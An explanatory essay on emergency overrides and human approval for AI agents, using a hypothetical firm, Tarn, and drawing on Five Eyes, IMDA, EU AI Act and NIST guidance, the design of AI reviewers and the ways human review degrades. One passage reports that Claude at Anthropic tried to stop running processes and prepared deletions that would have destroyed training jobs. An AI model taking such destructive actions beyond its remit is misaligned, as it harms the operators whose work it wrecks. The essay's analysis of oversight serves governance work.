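A protective emergency override lets its holder reduce access or pause an activity in a way that someone can later undo, while an expansive one lets its holder grant access or authority. If Tarn's agent wrongly suspends an account, an engineer can restore it in the morning. But if the agent wrongly gives a stranger access to customer records, removing that access later won't recover what the stranger has copied.

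The Five Eyes guidance treats restricting access differently from granting it. It recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly, and it says agents should never change their own privileges. IMDA advises organisations to deny an action by default when no human supervisor is reachable. That default is sensible for a request to grant access, but for a request to suspend a stolen account, it would leave the intruder logged in until a supervisor could be reached.

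Password resets show how easily an organisation can misclassify an action. Dayos lets its agent handle them because it considers them minor and fully reversible, while ISACA would require a person's approval. A reset changes nothing important if the account's owner asked for it, but it gives an impostor access to the account, and he keeps whatever he learns there even after a second reset. The action is therefore expansive, and its safety depends on how well the agent checks who is asking. The Dayos case study doesn't describe that check. It says that the user confirms the agent's proposal and that someone audits a sample of the agent's actions every two weeks, but an impostor would confirm the proposal, and an audit every two weeks is too infrequent to remove him from the account in time.

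Stopping something can also cause harm. The processes that Claude tried to stop at Anthropic were part of running work, and the deletions it had prepared would have destroyed training jobs. Suspending a doctor's account during an emergency could harm a patient even if the hospital restored it ten minutes later. An organisation has to ask whether it can recover everything lost during the pause, as well as whether it can switch the system back on.

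For Tarn, a reasonable protective override would let the agent suspend up to three accounts a night after an alarm from the monitoring system. The agent would alert the on-call engineer immediately, and only she could restore the accounts, because restoring one means granting access. Tarn would also keep an emergency account that the agent can't suspend, with its password in a safe, in case the agent locks out the engineer.

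### What the law and official guidance say

Of the main official texts, only the EU's AI Act is binding law. Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act counts many uses of AI in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure as high-risk. An agent that ranked Tarn's job applicants would usually count as high-risk, but one that merges code or repairs Tarn's database usually would not.

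Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it doesn't forbid agents to hold overrides. It has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, and an AI reviewer can't legally replace either of them. Some police, migration and border uses are exempt from this rule.

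The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The Five Eyes guidance, which is advisory, comes closest to a general ban. It tells organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. It also says that the system's designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary, and that a person should review any request to delete logs. But it leaves room for overrides on less serious actions. It suggests that several agents could jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and it recommends temporary credentials for privileged work. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate gave individuals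 the simpler advice to avoid giving agents broad access or decision-making authority.

Singapore's framework is also voluntary. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as guidance for organisations. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions but accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It allows elevated permissions if they expire and follow a defined escalation path. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so an engineer at Tarn who needs two approvals couldn't exempt her agent from them.

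An addendum for government bodies from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency says people must oversee agents either "in the loop", where they approve an action before it happens, or "on the loop", where they watch and can intervene. On-the-loop oversight is compatible with an override, although the addendum also calls for ways to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

NIST hasn't yet taken a position. Booth and colleagues want their project to cover the full range from human approval to autonomous action, and they list security agents that "take or recommend" actions as a possible subject. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing, says their paper drew more than 600 responses and that NIST plans a demonstration project. NIST is still collecting comments. The practice guide that should eventually follow will show example systems built with commercial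 products and is not meant to be a regulation.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement depends on how many requests people have to check. If Tarn's agents sent 200 requests a day and each took two minutes to check properly, an engineer would spend almost seven hours a day on them and would probably start to skim. With ten requests a day, she would need only 20 minutes and could look up whatever she didn't understand. The case for ordinary approval is strong at ten requests a day, but the case for overrides or AI reviewers is stronger at 200.

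To tell whether human approval is still working, IMDA suggests that organisations measure how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, but a fast response to a long request is a sign that the reviewer didn't check it properly, since nobody can check a 300-line script in four seconds.

The positions also differ on whether an agent and its reviewer will make the same mistakes. Two similar models may share a blind spot, but Anthropic's testers also caught very few of the commands that its AI reviewer missed. At Tarn, the AI reviewer could catch the mistake if Tarn recorded which jobs use each column and gave it that record. If only the engineer knows about the invoicing job, Tarn needs her approval.

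Whether someone can undo the action matters more than either of these disputes. If Tarn can restore the data in a minute, it can tolerate occasional mistakes by an agent or an AI reviewer and learn from them. For paying a stranger or deleting the only copy of a record, all three camps recommend human approval or come close to doing so. Anthropic advises it for high-stakes production changes, and Dayos keeps its agent away from such work.

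### Who answers for the result

The Five Eyes guidance describes a group of agents that approve payments together. When one payment goes wrong, the company can't tell which agent or design decision caused it, because each agent handled only part of the work and the logs are in different places. Ordinary approval seems to solve this problem by recording which person made the decision.

But recording an approver's name is of little use if the approver had no real chance to judge the request. An engineer who has to clear 200 prompts a day may take the blame for a mistake that her employer made likely. When Amazon blamed the Cost Explorer outage on user error, it didn't say whether the engineer using the agent had configured the faulty role. If someone else had, the engineer's actions only partly explain the outage.

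IMDA says that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do, as do the people who oversee those agents. Its framework describes how the accounting firm PwC Singapore divides this responsibility for a system that drafts reports. A named owner is responsible for making sure the system is suitable and properly overseen, a risk team advises on controls, and the developers maintain the safeguards. Staff must check a draft before they use it. An override removes the staff's check, so more of the responsibility falls on the owner and the developers.

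With a limited override, the administrator who granted it can answer for its scope, and the engineer who runs the agent can answer for the task she gave it. An AI reviewer makes responsibility harder to assign because an outside company usually supplies the model and may change it. IMDA advises organisations to settle security and performance obligations in their contracts with suppliers. A contract may let Tarn recover some of its losses, but Tarn's customers will still expect it to explain why their parcels went missing.

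Tarn should therefore name an owner for each override before the agent can use it, and let that person switch it off. If the owner has to ask another department to revoke the permission, she would be accountable for something she doesn't control.
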